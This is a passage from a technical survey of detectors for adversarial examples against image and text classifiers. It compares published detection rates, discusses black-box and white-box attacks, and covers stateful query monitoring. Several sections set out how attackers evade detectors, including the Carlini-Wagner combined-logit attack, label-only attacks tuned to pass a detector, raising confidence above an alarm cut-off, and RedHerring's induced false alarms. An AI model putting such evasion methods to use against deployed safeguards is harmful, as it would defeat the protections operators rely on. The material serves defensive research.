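| KD+BU | 61.8% | 84.9% | 28.0% | 0% |
| LID | 61.5% | 58.3% | 88.3% | 0% |
| NSS | 99.9% | 57.6% | 21.4% | 60.2% |
| Feature squeezing | 100.0% | 94.4% | 84.2% | 48.9% |
| MagNet | 98.3% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 8.4% |
| DNR | 60.0% | 34.6% | 38.8% | not tested |
| SFAD | 99.9% | 96.5% | 95.6% | 69.2% |
| NIC | 100% | 86.3% | 67.5% | 100% |

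Noise is hard to hide in digits on a plain background, which probably explains the high rates on MNIST. On Tiny-ImageNet, KD+BU and LID flagged no images, normal or adversarial. Their training data counts noisy copies as normal, so labeling every image normal is right about two-thirds of the time, and training the logistic regression apparently produced nothing better. NSS's 60.2% on Tiny-ImageNet came with a false positive rate of 21.8%.

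Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that HopSkipJump defeats LID by leaving images at the boundary, where the distances to neighbours are hard to interpret. If so, LID should also do poorly on CIFAR-10, but it caught 88.3% there.

Their comparison covered three other black-box attacks: one that changes a few pixels, one that rotates and shifts the image, and Square. On CIFAR-10, five of the eight detectors had a higher average detection rate on the four black-box attacks than on the white-box ones. MagNet caught 94.0% of the examples from Square, where the limit on the change to each pixel was between 32 and 80 brightness levels, but only 0.6% of those from HopSkipJump. Knowing that an attack is black-box is evidently not enough to predict whether a detector will work.

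### How far past the boundary

PGD searches for the highest loss, so it keeps changing the image after the label has changed. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search for the adversarial image closest to the original, which puts their results just past the decision boundary.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the line *x* = 1. Suppose the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's by 5(*x* − 1) and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 3. PGD ends at *x* = 3, where the wrong class has a score of 0.99995. HopSkipJump might end at *x* = 1.001, where that score is 0.501. If a detector was trained on the activations behind scores like 0.99995, the second image may have none of the features it learned to detect.

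In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether this difference in depth matters. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has a setting for how far the wrong class's logit must lead. At 0, the attack stops as soon as the label changes, while higher settings push the image further into the wrong class.

"ML-LOO: Detecting Adversarial Examples with Feature Attribution" compared LID with two other detectors that learn from attack examples. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from each class's cluster, adjusted for the cluster's shape. The other, the paper's own ML-LOO, blanks out each pixel in turn and records how much the predicted class's score falls. These falls vary more from pixel to pixel in an adversarial example near the boundary than in a normal image. ML-LOO measures this spread for the output and for neurons in several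 hidden layers, then feeds the results to logistic regression.

The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | Trained at 0, tested at 0 | Trained at 1 to 29, tested at 0 | Trained at 1 to 29, tested at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 98% | 6% | 43% |
| Mahalanobis | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| ML-LOO | 98% | 21% | 94% |

The attack and the classifier were the same throughout. All three detectors found nearly all the test examples just past the boundary when their training examples also lay there. When the training examples lay at a mixture of greater depths, LID did hardly better on those test examples than flagging images at random. A mismatch in depth between training and test examples is therefore enough to make a detector fail, and white-box attacks can cause one too.

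In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the detectors only on Carlini-Wagner examples at setting 0, then tried them on other attacks. These rates are again at 5% false positives:

| Tested on | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| PGD | 35% | 45% | 48% |
| FGSM | 17% | 22% | 14% |

Here, detectors built on a white-box attack found almost all of the Boundary Attack's examples but missed most of those from FGSM and PGD, two other white-box attacks. Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack all look for the smallest L2 distance and end close to the decision boundary. FGSM and PGD instead work within an L-infinity limit, which appears to vary from 1 to 8 brightness levels across the PGD examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that all the methods can detect attacks they haven't trained on, but detection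 rates of 14% to 22% on FGSM don't support that.

This result suggests that an operator who trains a detector on low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples may be well prepared for the Boundary Attack, while one who trains it on PGD examples may not be.

### Images that are easy to push back

Feature squeezing works better on images that lie close to the boundary. Suppose the simplification moves each image in the two-dimensional example 0.01 towards the original. HopSkipJump's image moves from 1.001 to 0.991, and the classifier labels it correctly again. PGD's image moves from 3 to 2.99, and its score hardly changes.

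The CIFAR-10 results from Aldahdooh and colleagues show this effect within a single white-box attack. As PGD's limit increases, feature squeezing detects fewer of its examples, while LID and NSS detect more:

| PGD's limit | Largest possible L2 distance | LID | NSS | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 7.4% | 73.6% |
| L2, 0.3125 | 0.31 | 51.8% | 8.8% | 67.1% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 78.0% | 13.7% | 45.4% |
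| L-infinity, 8 levels | 1.74 | 94.4% | 57.1% | 8.2% |
| L-infinity, 16 levels | 3.48 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 0.2% |

LID's false positive rate was much higher for the L2 attacks (17% to 23%) than for the L-infinity attacks (below 2%), so its real decline at small distances is steeper than the table shows.

Feature squeezing caught 84.2% of HopSkipJump's examples, which fits the top of this table. It caught only 17.8% of Square's, which fits the bottom, since Square makes large changes and isn't designed to stop at the boundary. An operator could run feature squeezing alongside a hidden-layer detector and flag an image if either raises an alarm. Each would catch attacks the other misses, but their false positive rates could add up.

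### How the change is spread over the pixels

FGSM and PGD under an L-infinity limit use the sign of each gradient entry, so they push many pixels all the way to the limit. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, and moving each by 8 brightness levels gives an L2 distance of 1.74. In tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.21 on a CIFAR-10 network, a typical change of about one brightness level per value.

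NSS is the best detector for studying this because it uses only the pixels, not the classifier. On CIFAR-10, it detected 87.6% of FGSM's examples and 57.1% of PGD's when both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. FGSM changes almost every value by the full 8 levels, while PGD's repeated steps can partly cancel out.

Perturbation size explains some of this, but apparently not all. On SVHN, NSS caught 95.5% of PGD's examples with an L-infinity limit of 8 levels, but only 2.3% with an L2 limit of 1. The L-infinity examples can be at most 1.74 times as far from the original, which seems too little to explain the gap. The pattern of the noise probably matters too. These experiments don't compare L2 and L-infinity perturbations of equal length, which would be a proper test.

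NSS also detected HopSkipJump's examples more often than those from PGD under an L2 limit. On SVHN, it detected 57.6% of HopSkipJump's examples and at most 2.3% of those from any L2 version of PGD. HopSkipJump builds its perturbation from random directions, and some leftover noise might be visible in the pixel statistics, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

Trained detectors may also learn the traces of one particular algorithm, such as the uniform steps that come from taking the sign of the gradient, but this too is a conjecture. To test it, a researcher would need to train a detector on one attack and see whether it misses another whose examples have the same depth, size and spread over the pixels.

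### Examples built on another model

A transfer attack from a substitute model can defeat a detector too. For CIFAR-10, Aldahdooh and colleagues used a substitute of the same design as the target, with one extra dropout layer (which switches off random units during training). They report the same false positive rates as in the white-box tests, which implies that they reused the detectors from those tests. This table compares PGD examples computed on the target with those computed on the substitute, both with a limit of 8 levels:

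| Detector | Gradients from the target | Gradients from the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 92.3% | 1.9% |
| LID | 94.4% | 2.8% |
| NSS | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| SFAD | 29.5% | 26.5% |

KD+BU and LID were trained on PGD examples but missed almost every PGD example from the substitute. The noise can't have changed much, because NSS, which uses only pixels, worked nearly as well as before. The difference must be mainly in how the target's hidden layers respond.

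A likely reason is that PGD moves the image far past the substitute's decision boundary, but not as far past the target's. The increase for feature squeezing supports this, since that detector works best on images near the boundary.

The target's layers may also respond differently because no two networks arrange their activations in quite the same way. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (October 2026) point out in *GraphRectify* that, for this reason, a detector trained on one classifier's hidden layers can't simply be moved to another. Their method learns a correction that makes the new classifier's activations usable by the old detector. An attacker's substitute has the same mismatch with the target, so PGD examples computed on it may never produce the activations that the detector has learned to flag.

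### Recent detectors with very high rates

Three detectors from 2025 and 2026 have much higher detection rates than most of those above, but none of the three papers tested its detector against the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump or any other label-only attack.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, April 2026) describes a detector that represents each classification as a graph. The nodes are parts of the network that responded to the image, and the connections show which parts fed into which. A second neural network learns to tell the graphs of normal images from those of adversarial ones. This is the only one of the three papers whose detector was trained on white-box attacks and tested separately on black-box ones.

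After training on FGSM, PGD and a stronger version of PGD, NeuroTrace classified 98.33% of images correctly in tests with each of three black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. Two of these, Square and SPSA, use the model's scores. The third, SIT, makes transfer attacks more effective.

The test appears to have been very small, since all the percentages fit 30 normal and 30 adversarial images per attack, with every adversarial image detected and one false alarm. A detector that finds all 30 adversarial images could still have a true detection rate as low as about 90%. With one false alarm in 30 normal images, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 15%.

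Ben Hmida and Khan also allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 brightness levels, which they call a relatively strong perturbation. That is almost ten times the 8-level limit for PGD above, so the test gives little evidence of whether the detector would catch an attack that shrinks its changes to a level or two. The detector is also slow, taking 16 to 21 seconds to build the graph of one CIFAR-10 image.

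*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector described as "universal", which adapts CLIP to distinguish normal photographs of faces from adversarial ones. When the detector was trained on one attack and tested on another, its accuracy ranged from 94.47% to 99.94%.

All eight attacks in the test use gradients, and most are variants of FGSM. The weakest result came from training on FGSM and testing on TIPIM, an attack designed to disguise a person's identity. Its macro-F1, a stricter measure that gives normal and adversarial images equal weight, was 84.39%. The evidence therefore supports generalisation within one family of attacks, but not the broader claim that the detector is "universal".

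*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, November 2026) protects a CLIP classifier and has by far the lowest false positive rate. Wan and Yang trained three small detectors on CLIP's hidden layers, using 8,000 pairs of normal and PGD images. They average the detectors' scores and set the threshold on 50,000 other normal images. A separate classifier then has to confirm each alarm.

VoteAlign flagged 27 of 100,000 normal ImageNet photographs, a false positive rate of 0.027%. At that threshold it detected between 99.48% and 100% of the adversarial examples from five attack settings: PGD with 40 steps, PGD with 100 steps, two versions of an improved PGD called APGD, and AutoAttack. The samples are large enough to trust these rates. The changes to the images were small, with an L-infinity limit of 3 brightness levels.

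AutoAttack is a standard sequence of attacks that ends with Square, so the test did include a black-box attack. But AutoAttack runs Square only on images where the gradient-based attacks have failed, and an undefended classifier would leave few such images, if any.

The older detectors in the same test show how much detection can depend on the choice of attack. The two APGD versions use the same search but maximise different losses. A detector called CSR found 98.79% of the examples from one version but 18.55% from the other, and another, TTP, fell from 99.77% to 59.08%. Wan and Yang trained neither detector on PGD examples, so overfitting to PGD can't fully explain these drops. VoteAlign scored 100% and 99.48% on the same two attacks, which is a good sign for its robustness. However, changing the loss alters the attack less than switching to one that stops at the boundary.

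### Is a white-box test enough?

A developer might argue that black-box tests are unnecessary, because a detector that withstands the most powerful attacker must also withstand weaker ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, make this argument for three attackers who know different amounts about the detector:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
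| Zero knowledge | Nothing about the detector, not even that it exists |
| Limited knowledge | The type of detector and how its developers trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data |
| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the detector's parameters |

Carlini and Wagner call the limited-knowledge attack "black-box", although the attacker may have full access to the classifier. They reason that if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge attack will fail too, because its task is strictly harder.

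A detector that stops the best possible white-box attack also stops black-box attacks, because an attacker who knows everything can do whatever a less informed attacker can, including running the Boundary Attack. If no image within the permitted distance both fools the classifier and passes the detector, no attacker can find one.

A detector that catches a particular run of PGD, a white-box attack, can still miss a black-box attack. Suppose a detector flags every image whose predicted class has a score above 0.999, and that few normal images score so high. In the two-dimensional example, PGD ends at 0.99995, so the detector always catches it. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, ends at 0.501, so the detector always misses it. A developer who tested only PGD would measure a detection rate of 100%, yet an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels can evade the detector without knowing that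 it exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker would also succeed by stopping PGD earlier.

The PGD run in this example is a zero-knowledge attack in Carlini and Wagner's terms, because it doesn't take the detector into account. "White-box" can describe access to the classifier, the detector or both, and their argument requires access to both.

Carlini and Wagner also show how to attack the two together. One of the ten detectors they studied is a separate network that outputs a positive number *Z*_D for an image it considers adversarial and a negative one otherwise. They added an extra class, "adversarial", to the classifier's *N* classes and gave it the logit

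$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where *Z*_F stands for the classifier's own logits. If the largest of these is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector raises an alarm. Running the Carlini-Wagner attack on this combined classifier therefore finds images that fool the classifier and pass the detector.

On MNIST, this detector had caught 98% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples. The combined attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than needed without a detector. All ten detectors failed against attacks designed for them, although a few forced the attacker to make noticeably larger changes to simple images.

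Even an attack that targets the detector can fail when the detector isn't robust. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much stronger than it is. Gradient masking can have the same effect, as it did when FGSM failed against defensive distillation. Feature squeezing carries this risk because rounding brightness to 32 levels makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack that includes the rounding step has to work around this problem, while a label-only attack avoids it because it doesn't use gradients.

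A label-only attacker can also adapt to a detector. The Boundary Attack needs only a yes-or-no answer for each image, and it could be set to accept only images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. If the service visibly rejects flagged images, every query reveals both results. Aldahdooh and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Ben Hmida and Khan, and Wan and Yang all tested attacks that ignored the detector, so their detection rates are for attackers who haven't tried this. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, by contrast, trained on PGD and then tested with attacks aimed at the classifier and detector together.

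## Detecting altered text

Developers of text detectors, unlike those of image detectors, have mostly worked with black-box attacks, especially synonym attacks such as PWWS and TextFooler. Their tests therefore usually omit character-level changes, and a detector that finds swapped words may be useless against misspellings.

### One altered sentence, four detectors

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example of a PWWS attack. A classifier was 99.9% confident that "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" was positive. After PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", the classifier labelled the text negative with 56.3% confidence.

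Their own detector, FGWS, replaces rare words with common ones. It counts how often each word occurs in the classifier's training texts. For each word below a frequency threshold, it collects synonyms from WordNet and near neighbours from a table of word vectors, then substitutes the most frequent candidate. Here it turns "impertinent" back into "smart" and "odoriferous" back into "sweet". The score for "negative" falls from 0.563 to 0.001, and FGWS flags the text as altered because the fall exceeds a second threshold.

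This works because PWWS tends to choose rarer words. In tests by Mozes and colleagues on IMDB reviews, the original words were typically about 12 times as common in the training texts as the words PWWS replaced them with.

WDR (word-level differential reaction) removes each word in turn and records how far the predicted class's logit still leads the highest other logit. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, explains that the result is more likely to be negative when the removed word came from an attacker. In this table, the first row follows from the real scores and the others are invented:

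| Word removed | Original sentence: lead of "positive" | Altered sentence: lead of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| smart / impertinent | 6.1 | −1.4 |
| sweet / odoriferous | 5.9 | −2.1 |
| playful | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| romantic | 6.5 | 0.7 |

WDR sorts the results for all the words and passes the sorted list to a small statistical model trained to distinguish lists from normal texts and lists from attacked texts.

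*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) introduced MLMD, which hides each word in turn and uses a language model to find the three most likely words for the gap. This seven-word sentence therefore produces 21 new texts. MLMD's score is the share of these texts that the classifier labels differently from the input. If all six texts that fill the gaps for "impertinent" and "odoriferous" change the label back to "positive" and no others do, the score is 6/21, or 0.29. Unaltered texts usually score close to zero.

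In *RTD-Guard* (March 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues detect altered text with ELECTRA, a network trained to spot replaced words in ordinary text. During that training, a small language model replaced about 15% of the words with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA had to find them. The researchers noticed that this task is very similar to finding an attacker's synonyms. Their detector masks the five most suspicious tokens (words or pieces of words) and measures how much the predicted class's score changes.

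Suppose RTD-Guard masks only "impertinent" and "odoriferous", because five masks would hide most of this short sentence. If the score for "negative" then falls from 0.563 to 0.02, the squared difference is 0.29, which is above the default threshold of 0.09.

The four detectors make different demands:

| Detector | What it needs from the classifier | Queries for this sentence | Use of attack examples |
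|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | scores, and word counts from the training texts | 2 | to tune the frequency threshold |
| WDR | scores | 8 | to train the detector |
| MLMD | labels | 22 | to set the alarm threshold |
| RTD-Guard | scores | 2 | none |

All four work rather like feature squeezing on images. PWWS leaves the altered sentence just past the decision boundary, so undoing part of the change is enough to restore the original label. An attacker who kept replacing words after the label changed might be harder to detect, although the text would read worse.

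### Misspelt words

Suppose TextBugger changes "awful" to "awfu1". The misspelling never occurs in the training texts, so FGWS treats it as a rare word and looks for a replacement. WordNet has no entry for "awfu1", and the table of word vectors probably has none either. FGWS then leaves the word unchanged, so the score doesn't change and the text isn't flagged.

Zhang and colleagues left FGWS out of their tests on TextBugger and DeepWordBug for this reason. WDR and MLMD don't have this problem because they remove or hide words without looking them up.

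Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only on word-level attacks, arguing that spell checkers often filter out typos easily. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also describes TextBugger's misspellings as easy for a spell checker to detect. But tests in the TextBugger paper showed that some attacks survive spelling correction. So an operator who combined a spell checker with RTD-Guard would not know how many of the remaining misspellings RTD-Guard catches.

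It might catch many of them, since a misspelt word also looks out of place. However, a subword tokenizer can split one misspelling into three pieces, as it does with "bosfon", so two misspelt words could use up all five masks.

Dong and colleagues' detector compares the outputs of two classifiers trained for the same task instead of examining words or letters. It flags a text if the labels differ or if the two sets of scores are too far apart. Comparing labels alone is not enough, because between 20% and 55% of the TextBugger texts that fooled one classifier also fooled the other. In one example, both classifiers gave the same wrong label, but their scores of 0.97 and 0.68 were far enough apart for the detector to flag the text.

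*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) presents LAROUSSE, a detector that compares a text's activations in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of training texts from the predicted class. It splits the training texts in two along each of 10,000 random directions and records the share on the same side as the new text. An unusual text often falls on the side with few training texts, so its average share is low. LAROUSSE needs white-box access but no attack examples.

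They tested it on nine attacks and concluded that word-level attacks are harder to detect than character-level ones, but their results for BERT don't seem to support this. The table shows the false positive rate when the detector catches 90% of the adversarial texts, so lower is better. The second detector uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how unlikely a text is.

| Attack | LAROUSSE | GPT-2 |
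|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 28.6% | 53.7% |
| TextBugger | 32.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepWordBug | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| Average of six word-level attacks | 30.9% | 60.7% |
| Average of three character-level attacks | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Character-level attacks were harder to detect on average with LAROUSSE, while word-level attacks were harder to detect with GPT-2, perhaps because a language model assigns a very low probability to misspelled text. In these figures, the harder type depends on the detector, although Colombo and colleagues may have grouped the attacks differently.

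### The 2025 comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared MLMD with FGWS, WDR and GradMask. GradMask masks the words with the largest gradients, which requires white-box access, and measures the change in the predicted class's score.

They report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate *R* with the precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

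Half of the test texts were adversarial. With that mix, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667, which is a better baseline than zero. Each cell gives the result for PWWS first and TextBugger second:

| Dataset and classifier | FGWS | WDR | GradMask | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 0.885 / – | 0.959 / 0.934 | 0.955 / 0.907 | 0.961 / 0.950 |
| AG News, ALBERT | 0.878 / – | 0.929 / 0.931 | 0.908 / 0.906 | 0.950 / 0.965 |
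| AG News, CNN | 0.895 / – | 0.911 / 0.916 | 0.836 / 0.802 | 0.965 / 0.958 |
| AG News, LSTM | 0.862 / – | 0.907 / 0.885 | 0.860 / 0.824 | 0.955 / 0.949 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.881 / – | 0.950 / 0.946 | 0.943 / 0.911 | 0.945 / 0.956 |
| IMDB, ALBERT | 0.649 / – | 0.807 / 0.893 | 0.951 / 0.901 | 0.950 / 0.951 |
| IMDB, CNN | 0.905 / – | 0.851 / 0.860 | 0.789 / 0.766 | 0.903 / 0.922 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.823 / – | 0.843 / 0.862 | 0.789 / 0.773 | 0.890 / 0.902 |

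(ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT.)

MLMD came first in 13 of the 16 comparisons and within 0.005 of first place in the other three. It did about equally well on PWWS and TextBugger. GradMask did worse on TextBugger than on PWWS with every classifier, by 0.03 on average. Its results were also much lower on the CNN and LSTM than on the two transformers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older networks give less extreme scores, so masking a word changes those scores less.

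FGWS's 0.649 for ALBERT on IMDB is lower than the score for flagging every text.

These scores would be much lower for a service that receives few attacks. A detector that catches 95% of adversarial texts and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones has an F1 of 0.95 when half the texts are adversarial, but about 0.28 when only one in 100 is.

Short texts are harder for all of these detectors. On the single sentences of SST2 with a BERT classifier, the three older detectors had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.80 against PWWS, and MLMD had 0.848. Rusert found that WDR was only 55.5% accurate against PWWS on short Rotten Tomatoes reviews with an ALBERT classifier, when guessing would give 50%. Each word carries more of the meaning in a short text, so removing one can change the classifier's scores a lot even when the text hasn't been altered.

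MLMD's weakness is that it needs many queries. A 43-word news item requires 129, plus one for the original text. A version called GradMLMD reduces the 129 to 39 by using gradients to pick the most important 30% of the words. Its F1 was usually within half a point of MLMD's, but it needs white-box access.

Zhang and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an adaptive attacker would struggle because an altered text would have to keep its wrong label even after the language model replaced its words with more natural ones.

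### What RTD-Guard adds

Zhu and colleagues tested their detector on AG News, IMDB and Yelp reviews, always with BERT as the classifier. The table shows the detection rate for PWWS at a false positive rate of 10%. The last column is the total time for 2,444 news items from a TextFooler test.

| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Yelp | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 66.2% | 33.3% | 37.6% | 123 s |
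| FGWS | 91.0% | 88.2% | 88.9% | 78 s |
| GradMask | 90.9% | 91.3% | 94.8% | 168 s |
| WDR | 94.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% | 384 s |
| RTD-Guard | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 35 s |

RTD-Guard was the most accurate and the fastest, although it uses no gradients or attack examples. But a 10% false positive rate is high, twice the 5% in the earlier example of a service with 10,000 inputs a day.

In one published example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an e-mail scam. The classifier switched from "science and technology" to "world news" with a score of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter". It also mistakenly masked "chief" in "police chief", which the attacker had not changed. The classifier still went back to "science and technology", with a score of 0.96.

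Zhu and colleagues use this kind of tolerance to explain why RTD-Guard does better than GradMask. In a normal text, the words with the largest gradients often carry its meaning, so masking them lowers the score and can cause a false alarm. The words that look most out of place are more often names and rare terms, and masking those has little effect on the score.

Once RTD-Guard has found the altered words, how it treats them makes little difference. On AG News, its F1 against PWWS was 0.946 when it masked the words, 0.938 when it deleted them and 0.940 when a language model replaced them. Replacement matters more for MLMD-type detectors. When Zhang and colleagues left the gaps unfilled in GradMLMD, its F1 on the same dataset and attack fell from 0.962 to 0.905.

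Small differences in scores between papers mean little, because results vary even for the same detector and attack. For FGWS on PWWS-altered IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier, the 2025 comparison reports an F1 of 0.881, the RTD-Guard paper reports 0.891, and Shen and colleagues report 0.808.

### Training on one attack, testing on another

The detector in "TextShield" measures how strongly the classifier's prediction depends on each word, using four gradient-based methods, and learns what the results look like for attacked texts. Shen and colleagues trained it on three black-box word-level attacks and tested it on a fourth. For the PWWS test, the training attacks were TextFooler and two genetic algorithms. They also tested detectors on Visual, a character-level attack that uses look-alike characters. The table gives F1 scores for AG News, IMDB and Yelp, in that order:

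| Detector | PWWS | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| TextShield | 0.922 / 0.927 / 0.918 | 0.849 / 0.849 / 0.851 |
| WDR | 0.901 / 0.892 / 0.892 | 0.800 / 0.806 / 0.817 |
| FGWS | 0.884 / 0.808 / 0.912 | 0.701 / 0.745 / 0.780 |

TextShield's detector generalised well to PWWS, but this is a mild test because all four word-level attacks replace words with similar ones. Its F1 was about 0.07 to 0.08 lower on Visual, and WDR's was about 0.08 to 0.10 lower. FGWS did worst on Visual on all three datasets, as expected, because it depends on finding synonyms.

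FGWS's detection rate also varies among word-level attacks. Mozes and colleagues tuned its frequency threshold on a simple attack that replaces randomly chosen words with their most damaging synonyms. On IMDB with a RoBERTa classifier, FGWS detected 92.0% of that attack's successful examples but 76.4% of those from PWWS, with a false positive rate of 9.3% for both. The tuning may not fully explain the difference, because PWWS also used more common replacement words, which are harder for FGWS to detect.

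An attacker could exploit this by using only replacements that are as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments, this rule made the attacks much weaker because it left fewer synonyms to choose from. Mozes and colleagues leave open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeed.

The claim that detectors built on white-box attacks miss black-box ones is untested for text in the studies cited here. None of them trained a detector on a gradient-based text attack, such as the character-level HotFlip, and then tested it on PWWS or black-box TextBugger. TextBugger would suit such a test because its white-box and black-box versions differ only in how they choose the words, so a researcher could train a detector on one version and test it on the other.

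### Causing false alarms on purpose

Moderators will stop checking a detector's alarms if too many of them are false. Rusert measured how easily an attacker could cause false alarms with an attack called RedHerring, which adds words to normal texts so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the right label. The attacker needs scores from both the detector and the classifier.

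The test covered WDR, FGWS and UAPAD. UAPAD adds the same precomputed perturbation to every text and flags the text if the label changes, on the assumption that adversarial examples lie close to the decision boundary. The table shows how many percentage points each detector's accuracy fell on normal texts after RedHerring had altered them:

| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Average |
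|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 26.4 | 20.3 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 38.7 |
| FGWS | 48.4 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| UAPAD | 45.3 | 20.5 | 48.9 | 41.3 | 39.0 |

The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on average, because the attack rejects words that would make the classifier err.

Whether these alarms are mistakes is debatable, since somebody has tampered with the text. Rusert counts them as false because the classifier's answer is still correct, and a moderator who sees a correct answer may well agree. Three people judged 40 texts of each kind, seeing both the classifier's and the detector's answers. Their majority verdict matched the detector's for 87% of the unaltered texts and 67% of the PWWS texts, but only 41% of the RedHerring texts.

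Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped little. Its accuracy on new RedHerring texts from Rotten Tomatoes rose from 3–11% to 12–16%, depending on the classifier.

Rusert proposes ignoring an alarm when the classifier's confidence is very high. PWWS usually leaves the classifier with low confidence, as with the 56.3% for the romantic comedy, whereas RedHerring doesn't lower it. With a cut-off of about 0.9 on AG News, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its accuracy on PWWS texts fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. Attackers could also easily exploit this check by replacing words until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label exceeded 90%, since the system would then ignore any alarm.

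## Detecting an attack from its queries

The detectors described so far judge one input at a time. An operator who records past queries can instead look for signs that someone is searching for an adversarial example. A white-box attacker runs this search on their own computer, so the target receives only the finished result. The Boundary Attack and its successors have to query the target throughout the search, so it receives a long series of slightly different versions of the same picture.

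Ordinary users rarely send a series of very similar queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that successive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of normal images, depending on the attack. Researchers call a defence stateful if its verdict on one query depends on earlier ones.

### The 2019 defence

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first stateful defence against adversarial examples. It assumes that every user needs an account, and it handles each query like this:

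1. An encoder, a small neural network, turns the image into 256 numbers.
2. The service measures the distance from this encoding to those it has saved from the same account, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the query, clears the account's history and bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.
4. Otherwise it saves the encoding and answers as usual.

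The encoder is there because pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Shifting a photograph slightly to one side changes most of its pixel values, although a person sees the same photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on two kinds of pairs, with the loss

$$L = \lVert e_i - e_p\rVert^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \lVert e_j - e_n\rVert^2\right)$$

Here *e*ᵢ and *e*ₚ are the encodings of an image and a shifted, rotated or otherwise altered copy of it, and the first term pulls them together. The encodings *e*ⱼ and *e*ₙ belong to two different images, and the second term pushes them apart until the distance between them is at least *m* (√10, or about 3.2).

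Chen and colleagues used only normal images to set the threshold. They chose it so that the defence would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 50 out of 50,000, if they all arrived as queries in random order. For plain pixel distance, the threshold was an L2 distance of 5.07, a typical change of 23 brightness levels per pixel value.

### Five stored queries

Suppose the encoder produces two numbers instead of 256, the service averages the three smallest distances instead of 50, and the threshold is 1. An attacker has sent three versions of a bagel, and a cat and a lorry to make the account look normal. The last two columns show the distances from two possible next queries, another version of the bagel at (2, 1) and a boat at (5, 1):

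| Stored query | Encoding | Distance from the new bagel | Distance from the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel, version 1 | (2.1, 1) | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Bagel, version 2 | (2, 1.2) | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Bagel, version 3 | (2.3, 1) | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Cat | (5, 5) | 5 | 4 |
| Lorry | (8, 9) | 10 | 8.5 |

The three smallest distances from the new bagel average 0.2, so the service flags it. The boat's average is 2.9, so the service answers normally. The cat and the lorry don't help the attacker, because the service uses only the three smallest distances. If it used all five, the new bagel's average would be 3.1 and the service wouldn't flag it.

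### What the Boundary Attack would cost

Chen and colleagues ran the targeted Boundary Attack on a CIFAR-10 network behind this defence, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels). The attack always succeeded, but it took 14,720 queries on average, and the defence detected it 288 times. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so would need 288 accounts to produce a single adversarial example. Chen and colleagues give a more cautious figure of 200 in the paper's text.

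These numbers give one detection per 51 queries. The service can't flag a query until it has stored 50, so it must have caught nearly every account as soon as it could.

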